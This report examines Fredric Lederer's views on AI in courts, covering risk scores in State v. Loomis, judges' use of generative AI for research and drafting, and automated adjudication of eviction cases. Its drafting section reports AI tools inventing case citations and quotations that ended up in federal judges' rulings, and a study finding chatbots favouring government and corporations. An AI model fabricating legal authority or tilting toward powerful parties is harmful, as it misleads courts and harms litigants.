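# Fredric Lederer on judges' use of AI and automated adjudication

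## Lederer's work on court technology and what he means by AI

Fredric Lederer is an American law professor who studies how technology affects trials. He teaches at William & Mary Law School in Williamsburg, Virginia, and directs its Center for Legal and Court Technology, which he founded in 1993. For most of his career he focused on screens, cameras and court reporters' equipment. Since 2018 he has also written and spoken about artificial intelligence (AI) in courts, where software already gives some judges predictions about defendants and has begun to handle small disputes with little or no human help. Roughly, he holds that courts should compare a machine with the justice people actually get rather than with an ideal judge.

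### From the law of evidence to the experimental courtroom

Lederer came to the subject from the law of evidence, the rules on what a court may hear and how it may use it. According to the Center for Legal & Court Technology's *Meet the team*, he served in the US Army's legal branch until 1980 and has worked as a prosecutor, defense counsel and trial judge. William & Mary Law School's faculty biography, *Fredric I. Lederer*, names him as primary co-author of the 1980 executive order that gave American military courts their rules of evidence. It also lists articles on scientific evidence from 1984 and 1986. He was working on how courts should treat technical results, which few judges can check for themselves, decades before he wrote about AI.

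The law school hired Lederer partly to build a trial practice course around its new courtroom, which in 1980 had small televisions for the jurors and a camera for showing them evidence. According to William & Mary Law School's profile of him, the Stenograph Corporation, which makes court-reporting equipment, supplied hardware and money in 1993 for a more ambitious effort. This became the Courtroom 21 Project, a joint venture with the neighboring National Center for State Courts that later took its present name. Companies lend the center equipment, which it tests in experimental cases that Lederer calls laboratory trials. He described several to a Florida chief judge, Donald Myers, in *Taking It to Trial* (2019), an October podcast interview from the Ninth Judicial Circuit Court of Florida. The center had tried a remote juror, and a virtual-reality court record that lets the viewer stand in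 the middle of the courtroom and look around. In another case, each juror saw a hologram of the heart and its vessels floating in front of them. Lederer thought the hologram was highly effective but not ready for ordinary use, because the image was too dark.

One of these trials used AI speech recognition to turn what everyone said into text. It was a mock court-martial (a military criminal trial) that law students held on April 5, 2019. Vergakis (2019) reported in *Navy looks to William & Mary for courtroom of future* that the Navy took part because a new law required the military to make the audio recording the official record. A typed transcript usually took months. The software, developed with a Denver company called For The Record, produced one almost immediately, told the speakers apart and linked the text to the audio. If the Navy adopted it, the panel members who serve as jurors could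 click on a line of testimony and hear it again. The software got a few phrases wrong and had trouble with some military jargon.

Lederer called the technology "revolutionary" but raised two concerns in the same article. He said the law may bar jurors from using parts of the audio and transcript, and that no one knew how long a verdict would take if everybody could replay the trial. Both concerns would remain even if the software produced a perfect transcript.

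### His warning about new technology

Six months later, in his interview with the Ninth Judicial Circuit Court of Florida, he generalized this kind of worry, saying that almost every time the center had used technology there had been "unpredictable side effects". He joked that it took at least 30 days after an installation to find out what they were. He gave two examples. In the first, the center showed a psychologist a carefully made animation of an airliner crash near Death Valley. Halfway through, the psychologist threw up his hands and called it useless because it showed lakes, and he said everyone knew there was no water near Las Vegas. The animation was correct, since there is water near Las Vegas. In the second, a police officer reconstructed a crime scene in still images but got a wall calendar wrong. A juror spotted the mistake and apparently persuaded the rest of the jury to believe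 nothing else in the reconstruction.

These are anecdotes, the second of which Lederer heard on a panel, and they cannot show how often such things happen. In both cases, though, the trouble lay in how people reacted to pictures that were accurate or very nearly so, and a test of the equipment alone would have missed it.

He was even more worried about AI. Judges and lawyers, he said, are "too quick to think we understand technology". He said they treat AI as just another computer program when it is "radically different", and that when they combine several new technologies they get effects nobody imagined. Giuffrida, Lederer and Vermeys had made the last point in *A Legal Perspective on the Trials and Tribulations of AI* (2018), where they argued that AI belongs to an "ecosystem" of connected devices and shared data, and that lawyers should ask how the parts affect one another. One of their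 examples is the smart contract, an agreement in computer code that carries out its own terms. If such a contract can learn and draws on contaminated data, it may do something neither party intended, even though nobody made a mistake in the code.

### What he has said, and when

Lederer's known statements on AI and courts are few. The main ones, in date order, with one on courtroom technology more generally, are these:

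- **2018.** Giuffrida and colleagues define AI for lawyers and ask who should answer for the harm it does.
- **October 2019.** In the Ninth Judicial Circuit Court of Florida's interview he forecasts that AI will come to resolve some small civil disputes.
- **Early 2020.** Lederer (2020), in *Here There Be Dragons*, tells judges that they will meet AI both in the cases before them and in their own daily work.
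- **2021.** Lederer (2021), in *The Evolving Technology-Augmented Courtroom Before, During, and After the Pandemic*, concludes that virtual hearings will outlast COVID-19.
- **May 2022.** Lederer's *Problematic AI* (2022), an essay for Harvard's Social Impact Review, proposes a three-question test for whether a use of AI is acceptable.
- **Early 2024.** Gless, Lederer and Weigend (2024), in *AI-Based Evidence in Criminal Trials?*, compare how American and German criminal courts should treat data that a device, such as a car, produces by itself.
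- **August 2024.** Grier (2024), in *AI, Holograms, and Law*, interviews him about AI-driven court records and other courtroom technology. This is his latest known statement.

Five of the seven publications came out before ChatGPT's public release in November 2022. Most of what Lederer has said concerns other technology, so readers have to work out how far it applies to judges who draft with chatbots.

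### What he means by AI

Giuffrida and colleagues found definitions of AI ranging from a world-conquering robot to an app that recommends a coat. Lederer uses the term more narrowly for machine learning, meaning software that changes its own programming as it learns from data. He gave this definition in the Ninth Judicial Circuit Court of Florida's interview and again in *Problematic AI*. In his view, much of what companies sold as AI at the time did not qualify. He judged in *Here There Be Dragons* that "true AI" was still at an early stage, except for software that handles human language. That was a fair description in early 2020 but is now out of date.

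Lederer's 2022 essay explains machine learning in steps, which the Navy's transcript can illustrate. Programmers first write an algorithm, a set of rules that a computer carries out. Then they train it on a large amount of data that people have labelled accurately. For speech recognition, that could be recordings paired with the correct words. The program extracts patterns from these examples, in this case which sounds tend to go with which words. When it receives a new recording, it returns the words that best fit those patterns. Lederer insists that the answer is always a probability, however certain it looks, and that it depends on the data. The program will tend to do badly with words that are rare in the training recordings, which may be what went wrong with the military jargon.

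Lederer treats one further step as the key to his account, which is that the program keeps changing as it receives new data in use. He gives the hypothetical example of a program meant to encourage healthy eating. If people keep reporting that fast food has made them healthier, the program will start to recommend fast food unless its designers have guarded against this. His real example is Tay, an experimental Microsoft chatbot that mimicked the people who wrote to it on Twitter in 2016. Microsoft took it down in less than a day because it had begun to produce racist and sexist messages. Clean training data would not have prevented either failure, since the bad data arrived after training.

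Lederer writes that AI analyzes data to discern "potential causation", the facts that bring about a result. This needs correcting, because ordinary training finds facts that occur together with a result, whether or not they caused it. Gless and colleagues give the example of a program trained to tell wolves from dogs. Most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, so the program learned to detect snow. The difference is serious in a courtroom, where a fact about a defendant may go along with later crime in the records without having caused any.

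The larger problem is the last step, because many systems in use do not keep learning. Developers train and release them, and the systems do not change until the developers issue a new version. The language models behind chatbots generally work this way. A conversation can affect later answers in the same conversation, but it does not change the underlying model. The Navy's software may have been similar. Company officials told Vergakis that they would keep working with the Navy to improve the speech recognition, which sounds like work for engineers rather than something the program would do itself in court.

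The 2024 paper defines AI more clearly. Gless and colleagues separate devices that only store data from those that developers have trained to evaluate it, such as a car's drowsiness alarm, and from those that can also modify their own code. They call only the last group AI. Oddly, this definition would exclude a speech recognizer that stays fixed after training, though Lederer had presented the 2019 transcript as a first for AI.

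How one defines AI affects what one thinks courts should worry about. In *Problematic AI*, Lederer says that people do not always know why an AI program gave a particular answer because the program keeps modifying itself. He had already warned in 2020 that it may be impossible to find out how an algorithm reached its conclusion. But Gless and colleagues rightly find the same "black box" in trained devices that never alter themselves, since the patterns these devices extract can be too complex for even an expert to trace.

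Self-modification adds a separate difficulty, which they illustrate by imagining the cross-examination of a BMW. Counsel asks whether the car used its original algorithm at the time of the collision. It did not, because the algorithm adjusts itself as the car drives, and the car cannot report when, how or why it changed. An expert can rerun a fixed system on the same input if someone has kept both, but if the system keeps learning, the version that produced the evidence may no longer exist.

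Lederer does not always keep to his strict sense of AI either. The 2022 essay describes risk assessment tools, which score how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a court date, as "non-machine learning technology". But the same paragraph describes the judge taking "the AI prediction" into account. The distinction matters because Lederer expects such tools to improve with time, and if they do not learn, any improvement has to come from the companies that revise them.

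Lederer remarks that AI is not simply a computer program, but Giuffrida and colleagues tell lawyers to think of it as software. They quote a Canadian judge who said in the 1980s that "computers are not cognitive", whatever words like "memory" and "understand" may suggest. The two statements are compatible if Lederer is contrasting AI with programs whose every rule a person wrote. Machine learning is software too, but much of its behavior comes from data, so a person can't tell what it will do by reading the code.

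### Three jobs for a machine in judging

What a court lets an AI system do is a separate question from how the system learns. Lederer discusses very different uses of AI in court but doesn't sort them by how much of the judge's work the machine takes over. The three-part division that follows is this report's, not Lederer's.

A machine can search for earlier cases, summarize filings or draft an order. WVU Today's *WVU legal expert finds judges cautiously adopting AI while guarding human authority* (2026) describes research finding that some American judges are now exploring generative AI, the kind that writes text, for mundane tasks while guarding their control over decisions. Mistakes in this work can be embarrassing, but a judge who takes the time can check a quotation or citation against its source.

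A machine can also predict a fact that the judge needs. Giuffrida and colleagues give the example of a judge who consults a digital report on the probability that an offender will commit another crime before sentencing them. Lie detection would be another example. In *Trial Practice in a World of Modern Technology*, a set of slides for lawyers, Lederer says that companies are working on lie detection with AI, but whether it will be accurate "is unclear!" A prediction is much harder to check than a draft. The future crime has not happened, and may never happen, so the judge can only ask how well the tool has done with other people. Drafting and prediction are both decision support, because the software supplies a text or a number and the judge makes the decision.

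The remaining job is automated adjudication, in which AI decides the case and no human judge makes the initial decision. The closest example in Lederer's interview with the Ninth Judicial Circuit Court of Florida is a Canadian service involving his colleague Nicolas Vermeys. Lederer said that AI ran the service and that it let people resolve disputes about apartments without judges or lawyers. His description doesn't make clear whether the software imposed an outcome, which would be automated adjudication, or helped the two sides agree on one.

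Whether software supports a judge's decision or makes it depends on the judge as well as the software. A judge who signs a machine's draft without reading it, or who always follows a risk score, has handed over the decision, even if the order carries the judge's name.

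## Judges using AI to assess risk, research and draft

In a 2022 Social Impact Review essay, Lederer tests a proposed use of AI with three questions. Is it likely to be no worse than "current reasonable human analysis and decision-making"? Does it reflect reasonable efforts to remove inaccuracy and bias? Is there a reasonable chance that, with time to develop, it will become fairer and more accurate than people?

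The test rests on the view that courts should compare AI with "the average, normal person", not with an imaginary all-knowing sage. Lederer accepts that some uses may be too dangerous to tolerate any error, and he notes the objection that only humans should make certain fundamental decisions. But he doesn't say how to recognize such cases, or what a court should do if one answer is yes and another is no. His benchmark also shifts a little between average and reasonable decisions, which aren't always the same. If judges generally sentence badly, as he believes, a tool could match their decisions and still fall short of reasonable ones.

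### Eric Loomis and his risk score

Lederer applies the test to *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided on July 13, 2016 (his essay misdates it to 2017). Prosecutors said that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The trial judge ordered a background report before sentencing, which included a risk assessment.

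The assessment came from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), a tool made by Northpointe. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016) explained for the court in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* how it works. COMPAS uses information from the defendant's criminal file and an interview. Loomis's report listed 21 questions and answers about his past, including that police had arrested him 12 times. The tool produces three scores from one to ten, for the risk of reoffending before trial, of reoffending in general and of violence. Loomis scored high on all three.

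A score describes people who resemble the defendant rather than the defendant as an individual. Wisconsin's corrections department warned its staff that someone who is young and unemployed, was first arrested at an early age and has a history of failing on supervision will get a medium or high score for violence even if they have never committed a violent offense. The background report also said that judges shouldn't use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. The trial judge nevertheless mentioned the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record when he ruled out probation. He imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision.

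Loomis argued that this violated due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure before the government takes away someone's liberty. Northpointe treated its method as a trade secret and would not reveal how it weighed the answers, so Loomis could not test whether his score was accurate. The court replied that he could check the 21 answers and dispute the resulting score. That answered only part of his objection. He could have shown that police had arrested him ten times rather than 12, but not that the program gave the arrests too much weight, because nobody in the courtroom knew how much they counted. His expert testified that the judge didn't know whether COMPAS had compared Loomis with people from Wisconsin or some other state.

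Loomis also objected that the score was based on group data and factored in his gender. The court answered that group data can help a judge who also looks at the individual, and that including gender makes predictions more accurate because men reoffend more often than women.

The court upheld the sentence but limited the use of COMPAS. Judges may not use a score to decide whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, or let it settle whether the offender can live safely in the community. They must give other reasons that independently support the sentence. Any background report with a COMPAS score must also warn the judge about the tool's secrecy, its reliance on group data, the possible racial disparity in its scores and the lack of a validation study in Wisconsin, and say that Northpointe didn't develop it for sentencing.

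These limits are hard to apply. A judge may use the score to decide whether an offender can be safely supervised in the community, but not to decide whether to send him to prison, and a judge who rules out probation decides both questions at once. The court avoided this difficulty by finding that the trial judge had given the score "little or no weight". It relied heavily on the judge's statement, made after Loomis had challenged the sentence, that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the score.

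Two justices agreed with the result but were uneasy about the opinion. Chief Justice Patience Roggensack wrote separately to insist that judges may consider a score but may not rely on it. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked, had got few answers, and had still refused to let Northpointe file a brief. Freeman (2016), in *Algorithmic Injustice*, went further, arguing that the court had failed to protect Loomis's due process rights.

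### How well judges do without a score

Lederer thinks the key to the ruling is Wisconsin's preference for sentencing based on evidence. He shares the court's distrust of intuition, and calls human sentencing arbitrary and sometimes capricious. People who committed a crime together often get very different sentences if courts try them separately, and sentences differ by race. He adds that judges mostly don't have to explain their sentences, but this fits his own example poorly, because Bradley's opinion treats an unexplained sentence as an error.

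His only figures concern bail. He quotes the National Center for State Courts on a study of more than 70,000 felony defendants in the 75 largest US counties between 1990 and 2006. Half of the people judges detained had less than a 20% chance of rearrest, while an equivalent number of those they released were more likely to commit a crime.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. Nobody can observe what a jailed person would have done if released, so someone has to estimate it, usually from people with similar records whom judges released. But the judge may have jailed that person because of something the records leave out, such as a gang tattoo.

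Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review the research on risk assessment and describe a 2018 study by Kleinberg and colleagues that handles this problem more carefully. The courts in that study assigned bail cases at random to judges, some of whom were much more lenient than others. The researchers could therefore use the behavior of people released by lenient judges to estimate how similar people jailed by stricter judges would have behaved if released. They found that judges released defendants with a 75% risk of misconduct, mostly failing to appear in court, at nearly the same rate as those with a 48% risk. Judges put too much weight on the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offenses and to treat lower-risk people accused of serious offenses as dangerous. In simulations, the researchers' algorithm could cut misconduct by up to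 24.7% or the number of people in jail by up to 41.9%, while also reducing racial disparities.

That supports Lederer's low opinion of unaided judges, but it isn't evidence for COMPAS, because Kleinberg and colleagues trained their own machine learning program. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared judges with a tool in actual use, the Public Safety Assessment, which turns nine factors into a score for pretrial decisions, and the judges did better. The tool wrongly classified more people as likely to reoffend than the judges did, and its cash bail recommendations were unnecessarily harsh. So whether AI is "no worse" than a judge depends heavily on the tool.

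### The dispute over racial bias

The Wisconsin court cited an analysis by the news organization ProPublica of 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. The analysis found that COMPAS was far more likely to overrate the risk of black defendants than of white ones, and that it wrongly rated white defendants as low risk more often than black ones. Lederer notes that Northpointe disputed the analysis, and he refers readers to work in the Harvard Data Science Review that, he says, found COMPAS very complicated but not racially biased.

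Such findings can both be correct if they measure different things. Suppose that 50 out of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 out of 100 in another. A tool flags 40 people in the first group, of whom 30 reoffend, and 16 in the second, of whom 12 reoffend. In both groups, a flagged person has a 75% chance of reoffending, and the tool catches 60% of those who will reoffend. Yet it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people in the first group who will not reoffend (20%), and only 4 of the 80 in the second (5%). Dyevre and Shahvaroughi explain that when groups reoffend at different rates, a tool cannot give them both the same chance of reoffending when flagged and the same error rates.

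Answering Lederer's second question therefore requires deciding which kind of inequality counts as bias, and he doesn't say which. A company that works hard to remove one kind may well increase the other.

### Lederer's answers

Lederer thinks the use of COMPAS in *Loomis* passes his test. On the first question, he says that courts that let judges use scores, without deferring to them completely, do no worse than courts without scores. On the second, he says that scholars and the public have discussed the tools' limits at length and that work to improve them seems to be under way. On the third, he says that technology will probably improve while human ability "appears to be largely fixed". He also argues that if the court had held that COMPAS's defects violated due process, companies would have concluded that further development wasn't worth the money.

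The second answer is the weakest. Public criticism of a tool isn't an effort by its maker to fix it, and a court can't see what the maker has done while the method is secret. Lederer could have pointed to better evidence in Bradley's opinion, which cites a New York study that found COMPAS's predictions satisfactory and a 2010 California study in which the general score, though not the violence score, met the usual standard. But Wisconsin chose COMPAS for statewide use in 2012 and four years later still had no completed study of how well it worked on offenders there.

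I don't find much support for the incentive argument in the case either.

Loomis objected only to risk scores at sentencing. Northpointe had designed COMPAS for corrections departments, which could have kept using it for treatment and supervision if he had won. A ruling against secret scores might have pushed the company to publish its method.

The third answer is Lederer's forecast that these tools will improve as AI does. But by his own description they don't learn, so advances in machine learning wouldn't necessarily improve them. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that it roughly adds up weighted factors, as older statistical tools do. They found only one machine learning system actually used to predict crime risk, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Switching to machine learning might not help much, because its advantage is greatest with rich data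 such as video or text, and risk tools work from a few facts such as age and criminal record. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only four facts (gender, age, age at first arrest and number of prior arrests) did as well as COMPAS.

Researchers often grade risk tools by how often they give a person who reoffended a higher score than a person who didn't. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report an average of 0.66 for general offending in a 2012 analysis, and a range of 0.64 to 0.73 in a 2021 review of pretrial tools. These figures cover different tools, so they can't establish a trend, but they give little reason to expect rapid progress.

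### What judges do with the scores

Lederer's first answer assumes that judges will keep using their own judgment. But he also warns that people may give "undue weight" to a prediction from something called artificial intelligence, especially since most lawyers and judges have no technical background.

The evidence so far suggests he needn't have worried so much. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe the first randomized field trial of a risk tool in court, with a sample of 1,891. Judges who received the Public Safety Assessment's recommendations followed them 70% of the time, but made about as many mistakes as judges did without the recommendations. The 70% overstates the tool's influence, since a judge who agreed with a recommendation might have made the same decision anyway. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool faded over time.

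If judges often ignore the scores, Lederer faces another problem, because that limits both the harm bad scores do and the good that better ones could do. His third question is whether the tool will improve, not whether judges' decisions will improve with it. To get the gains that Kleinberg and colleagues simulated, judges would have to follow the algorithm when they disagree with it, which comes close to the reliance that Roggensack said due process forbids.

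Angelova and colleagues studied 62 judges and found that some made better decisions than the algorithm recommended when they disagreed with it. Those judges were less likely to release people facing violent charges. The judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with out-of-state addresses, though an address is a poor guide to misconduct. Lederer mentions in passing that risk assessments might help judges recognize their own biases, which looks like a more promising use than giving every judge the same risk score.

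Judges also can't easily tell how much a number has swayed them. Experiments have found that judges are prone to anchoring, in which a figure they have seen pulls their own estimate toward it. The judge who sentenced Loomis may therefore have been sincere but mistaken when he said that the score made no difference.

### Research and drafting

Lederer has written little about judges who use AI to research or draft. In *Here There Be Dragons*, Lederer told judges to expect AI in their daily work, but the article is mainly about other subjects. Judge John Allen, who introduced the journal issue in which it appeared, describes the article as covering legal disputes that involve AI and then AI's effect on court administration (Allen, 2020, *Artificial Intelligence in Our Legal System*).

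Many judges now use AI in their daily work, though the reported share depends on who is asked. The National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI* draws on interviews with 13 judges in October and November 2025. All of them used generative AI, but they were early adopters, so this doesn't show how common its use is among judges generally. In a survey of state and local courts that Thomson Reuters (2025) published in July, only 17% of judges and court staff said their court was using generative AI.

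Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reports that the judges interviewed mostly used AI for low-risk tasks such as planning training or generating ideas for speeches. Some had tried drafting opinions with it, but only after deciding the case themselves. Several compared it to an intern and asked it only questions whose answers they roughly knew. Others avoided it for legal research because checking the results took as long as doing the research themselves.

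Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025 for *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026) and got 112 responses. About 62% had used at least one of the listed AI tools in their work, but only 22% did so weekly or daily. The 62% figure is uncertain because 15 judges who reported using a tool later said they didn't use AI in their work. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. Only two judges (1.8%) used AI to draft documents for filing in a case, and two said they used it to make decisions. Judges with a strong interest in AI may have been more likely to reply, or less willing to admit what they do.

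Judge Xavier Rodriguez of Texas, who co-wrote the survey, is enthusiastic about AI. He told Wu (2026), in *Judges using AI to draft rulings, prepare for hearings*, that AI instantly produces a chronology that would take his clerks up to an hour. In areas of law he knows well, he sometimes has it draft the ruling after he has reached a decision. Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that he also wrote a 130-page set of findings in the usual way, then had an AI tool draft findings for the same case. He estimated that AI could have cut the parties' wait from ten months to two, including time to check the draft. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that another federal judge, Anthony Porcelli of Florida, has used AI to research a question during a hearing.

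In 2025, two other federal judges, Henry Wingate of Mississippi and Julien Neals of New Jersey, issued rulings with citations to cases that didn't exist, invented quotations and false accounts of what a plaintiff had alleged. Both judges later withdrew their rulings. Wu reports that they blamed a clerk and an intern who had used AI, and that the lawyers in the cases found the mistakes. Neals then banned generative AI from research and drafting in his chambers. In the federal survey, judges reported more AI use by their staff than by themselves, and some didn't know whether their staff used it at all.

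Lederer has not applied his three questions to drafting, so any application is an inference. The first question would compare AI with the clerks and interns who already write many drafts and also make mistakes, but inventing cases is a less familiar kind of mistake. One judge told Jaitley and colleagues that a clerk had finished a memo and then asked an AI tool to write one on the same question, and that ten of the 11 cases the tool cited were fake. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told Wu that judges "just can't gamble" on technology known to make things up. Lederer would presumably ask how often judges err without AI. The surveys measure how many judges use AI, but not how many errors judges make with or without it.

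On the second question, judges' chambers have to do much of the work themselves. The ABA Journal describes guidelines by five judges and a computer scientist that accept AI for research and routine orders but warn users to expect errors. In the federal survey, 24% of judges had no official policy on AI, and 61% either had not been offered training by their court or weren't sure. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) reports that the National Center for State Courts knew of no state court system that required AI training for judges.

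Lederer's forecast of improvement is safer for drafting than for risk scores, because the language models behind drafting tools have improved quickly. Improvement is harder to define for drafting, though, because lawyers can disagree indefinitely about whether an opinion is right, while courts can check a risk score against whether the defendant returns.

Better drafts may also be harder to check. In *The tool followed my instructions*, Judge Schlegel describes an AI memo that set out the issues, worked through the record and contained no obvious inventions. He thought it looked like the work of a serious research attorney. Then his law clerk said she thought the matter was moot, meaning the court had nothing left to decide, and she was right. Checking the memo's citations would not have revealed the problem.

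## Whether machines should decide cases

Lederer's main remarks on automated adjudication take up a few minutes of his October 2019 interview with the Ninth Judicial Circuit Court of Florida. He wondered at what point courts would use AI to resolve "relatively small, particularly civil disputes". He said he would once have added "if any", but he now thought the day was "coming faster than ever". A moment later he called human judges "utterly critical and irreplaceable", which seems to conflict with his earlier remark.

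Lederer made the second claim in reply to his host, Judge Myers, who had heard of software that predicted the outcome of patent disputes with up to 90% accuracy, apparently without using any patent law. Lederer said that the American and British legal systems depend on judges being able to change the law, usually slowly, as they interpret constitutions and statutes. He saw a "high probability" that computers could not do this adequately. Software that learns from past outcomes may predict new ones well, but accurate predictions don't show whether the law should change.

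The two claims are compatible if machines decide small disputes under settled law and people decide the cases that might change the law. Lederer didn't spell out that division, and it is harder to make than it seems.

### The examples behind the forecast

Besides the Canadian apartment service, Lederer cited Utah's small-claims system, which he called "human augmented". Judge Myers cited eBay, which he said resolved some 60 million disputes a year online. Lederer agreed that eBay had done very well but said it dealt with a very limited type of case. Tracking data may settle a buyer's claim that a parcel never arrived. A mistaken eviction is much harder to undo than a mistaken refund, which costs somebody the price of the parcel.

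The best-known example at the time was a reported project in Estonia, though the country's Ministry of Justice said in February 2022 that no such project had existed. Crootof (2019), in *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological-Legal Lock-In*, repeated a press report that an Estonian team was designing an AI system to decide claims of up to €7,000. According to the report, the system would start with contract disputes, analyze the documents each side uploaded and reach a first decision, which the loser could appeal to a human judge.

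### The eviction argument

Lederer's argument for machine decisions rests mostly on evictions, an example he admitted to using "way too often". He believed that in many states roughly 97% of people facing eviction have no lawyer, while nearly all landlords have one. He agreed that free lawyers and enough judges would be better than a machine, but he was certain that taxpayers wouldn't pay for them, so he saw the choice as between the present system and a technological one. He concluded that if the technology "runs reasonably well", it will be better than what tenants have now, and that it doesn't need to match the best process imaginable. He later built the same comparison into the first question of his 2022 test.

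Lederer gave the figures from memory, but his argument depends only on a large gap between the two sides, so it would hold even if he was somewhat wrong. His premise about taxpayers is weaker, because New York City had passed a law in 2017 to provide lawyers for low-income tenants facing eviction. Taxpayers in at least one large city were already funding part of what he said they would not fund.

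The last step needs more support than he gave it. Tenants without lawyers lose partly because they don't know which facts matter. Suppose a tenant stopped paying rent because the heating failed. In many states that can be a defense, but if she doesn't mention it, the judge may never find out. A machine that reads the landlord's papers and her two-line reply would miss it too. To do better, it would have to ask her about the heating, as a lawyer would. But a program that can do that could also advise her and leave the decision to a judge. Lederer didn't consider this option, which seems to fit the problem he described better than a machine judge.

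It's also unclear how anyone would know whether the system runs reasonably well. *Accuracy and the Robot Judge* (Hasday, 2025) suggests testing whether a machine is better than lower-level judges at matching what human judges decide on appeal. That would work poorly for evictions, because tenants without lawyers presumably seldom appeal, so the comparison would miss the mistakes that hurt them most. A court could instead pay housing lawyers to fully investigate a random sample of cases, and check how often the machine and the existing court got them right.

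One objection to Lederer's argument is that faster decisions may mainly help landlords. Landlords bring the cases, and delay usually costs them rent while the tenant keeps a home. A machine that cleared the backlog could therefore make many tenants worse off even if it decided every case correctly. It might also favor one side. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, asked chatbots whether various kinds of behavior were legally reasonable and found their answers more favorable to the government and corporations than people's were. Some landlords are public housing authorities or property companies, though many are neither.

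The best reply is that a legislature can set a waiting period, which would protect every tenant, whereas a backlog protects only those whose cases land in a slow court. Bias toward companies may also be easier to find in a machine than in a judge, because a tester can rerun the same case with an individual as the landlord. These protections work only if someone sets the waiting period and runs the tests. Lederer's phrase "reasonably well" doesn't require either, and a court administrator could apply it to a system that is cheap and quick but evicts more people.

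A cheap machine might also remove the pressure to fund courts. Reformers can point to overcrowded eviction courts as evidence of the problem, and they would lose that evidence if a website quietly disposed of the cases. Lederer could reply that this pressure has achieved little in most places, and that today's tenants shouldn't have to put up with a bad process for the sake of a reform that may never come. That reply is persuasive in a state where nobody is proposing to pay for lawyers, but in a city that is considering it, opponents could use the machine as an excuse to vote no. The strength of the eviction argument therefore depends a good deal on local politics, and a court that adopted a machine on these grounds would have reason to reconsider if money for lawyers became available.

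### Applying the law and changing it

When Lederer doubted that computers could change the law adequately, no program could write a passable judicial opinion, but language models now can. Eric Posner, the Chicago law professor who warned judges against gambling on AI, said in an April 2026 lecture that AI-written opinions can be hard to tell from a human judge's, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*. He has also helped run two experiments comparing AI with judges.

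In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that other researchers had already tested on 31 US federal judges and a group of law students. The case had four versions, which varied whether the defendant was sympathetic and whether the lower court had followed precedent (earlier rulings on the same point). Sympathy influenced the judges more than precedent did, while the reverse was true of GPT-4o and the students. The sample of judges was small, with about eight per version.

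Posner and Saran then tried to make GPT-4o behave more like a judge. In a summary of the study, *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), they report asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly telling it to consider sympathy. Its responses sometimes mentioned the sympathetic facts but always treated them as legally irrelevant.

The second experiment used newer models and a more technical question. Participants played a judge in Wyoming or South Dakota who had to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law governed a lawsuit over a car accident. The governing doctrine was a firm rule in one version and a flexible standard that left more to the judge in the other. The human judges gave inconsistent answers and made some factual and legal errors. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law every time under both doctrines. However, the experiment counted any departure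 from the law as an error, and some of the judges' departures under the flexible standard may have been a legitimate use of discretion.

In a passage quoted by Norton, a federal bankruptcy judge in Missouri, Posner and Saran argue that "the apparent weakness of human judges is actually a strength". Human judges, they say, can depart from a rule when following it would turn out badly. They take the similarity between GPT-4o's decisions and the students' as a clue that it did worse than the judges, since few people would want students to decide cases.

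The student comparison is weaker than it sounds. Students would make poor judges for many reasons, including inexperience with evidence and witnesses, so sharing one habit with them doesn't show that the habit is a fault. A judge who goes easier on a likable defendant isn't obviously being wise either, and Lederer complains about this sort of arbitrariness in sentencing. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) found that simple formulas capture many judges' decisions, but that the formulas differ from judge to judge, so defendants get unequal treatment. If judges depart from the law in equally personal ways, some departures will be merciful, but others will only reflect which judge the defendant happened to get.

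Baseball has a similar problem. Hasday notes that human umpires get about 8% of ball and strike calls wrong, and that even critics of robot umpires, which the top minor league has used, concede that the machines are more accurate. But the written rule makes a pitch that barely clips the bottom front edge of the strike zone a strike, while human umpires usually call it a ball, as players and fans expect. A machine that applies the written rule exactly therefore changes the game, even though its calls are more accurate under that rule.

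Choosing between Kansas and Nebraska law is also a fairly well-defined task. One federal appeals judge asked an AI model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. *Not ready for the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) found that language models gave unstable answers to questions about the meaning of legal texts, and that their answers often differed from people's. Newer models may be more stable, but a year later Patel and colleagues still found chatbots occasionally treating a variable standard as a fixed rule.

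All these studies concern applying the law. Posner's two experiments measured answers against existing law, so neither tested whether a model could revise it. Small-claims judges have to follow precedent, so the results give some support to Lederer's forecast about small disputes. They are also consistent with his doubt about machines changing the law, but they don't test it. To test that doubt, researchers could give models and judges cases in which a precedent had started to produce bad results, then have experienced lawyers grade their reasons for keeping or overruling it without knowing who wrote them.

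Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) argues in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that accurately predicting what a good judge would decide wouldn't be enough, because a system's predictions would come from correlations between things like patterns of syntax in legal texts. But a tenant who keeps her home may not care how the system reached its decision. The objection is stronger when a good judge would depart from earlier texts, because the correlations would then lead the system to the wrong decision.

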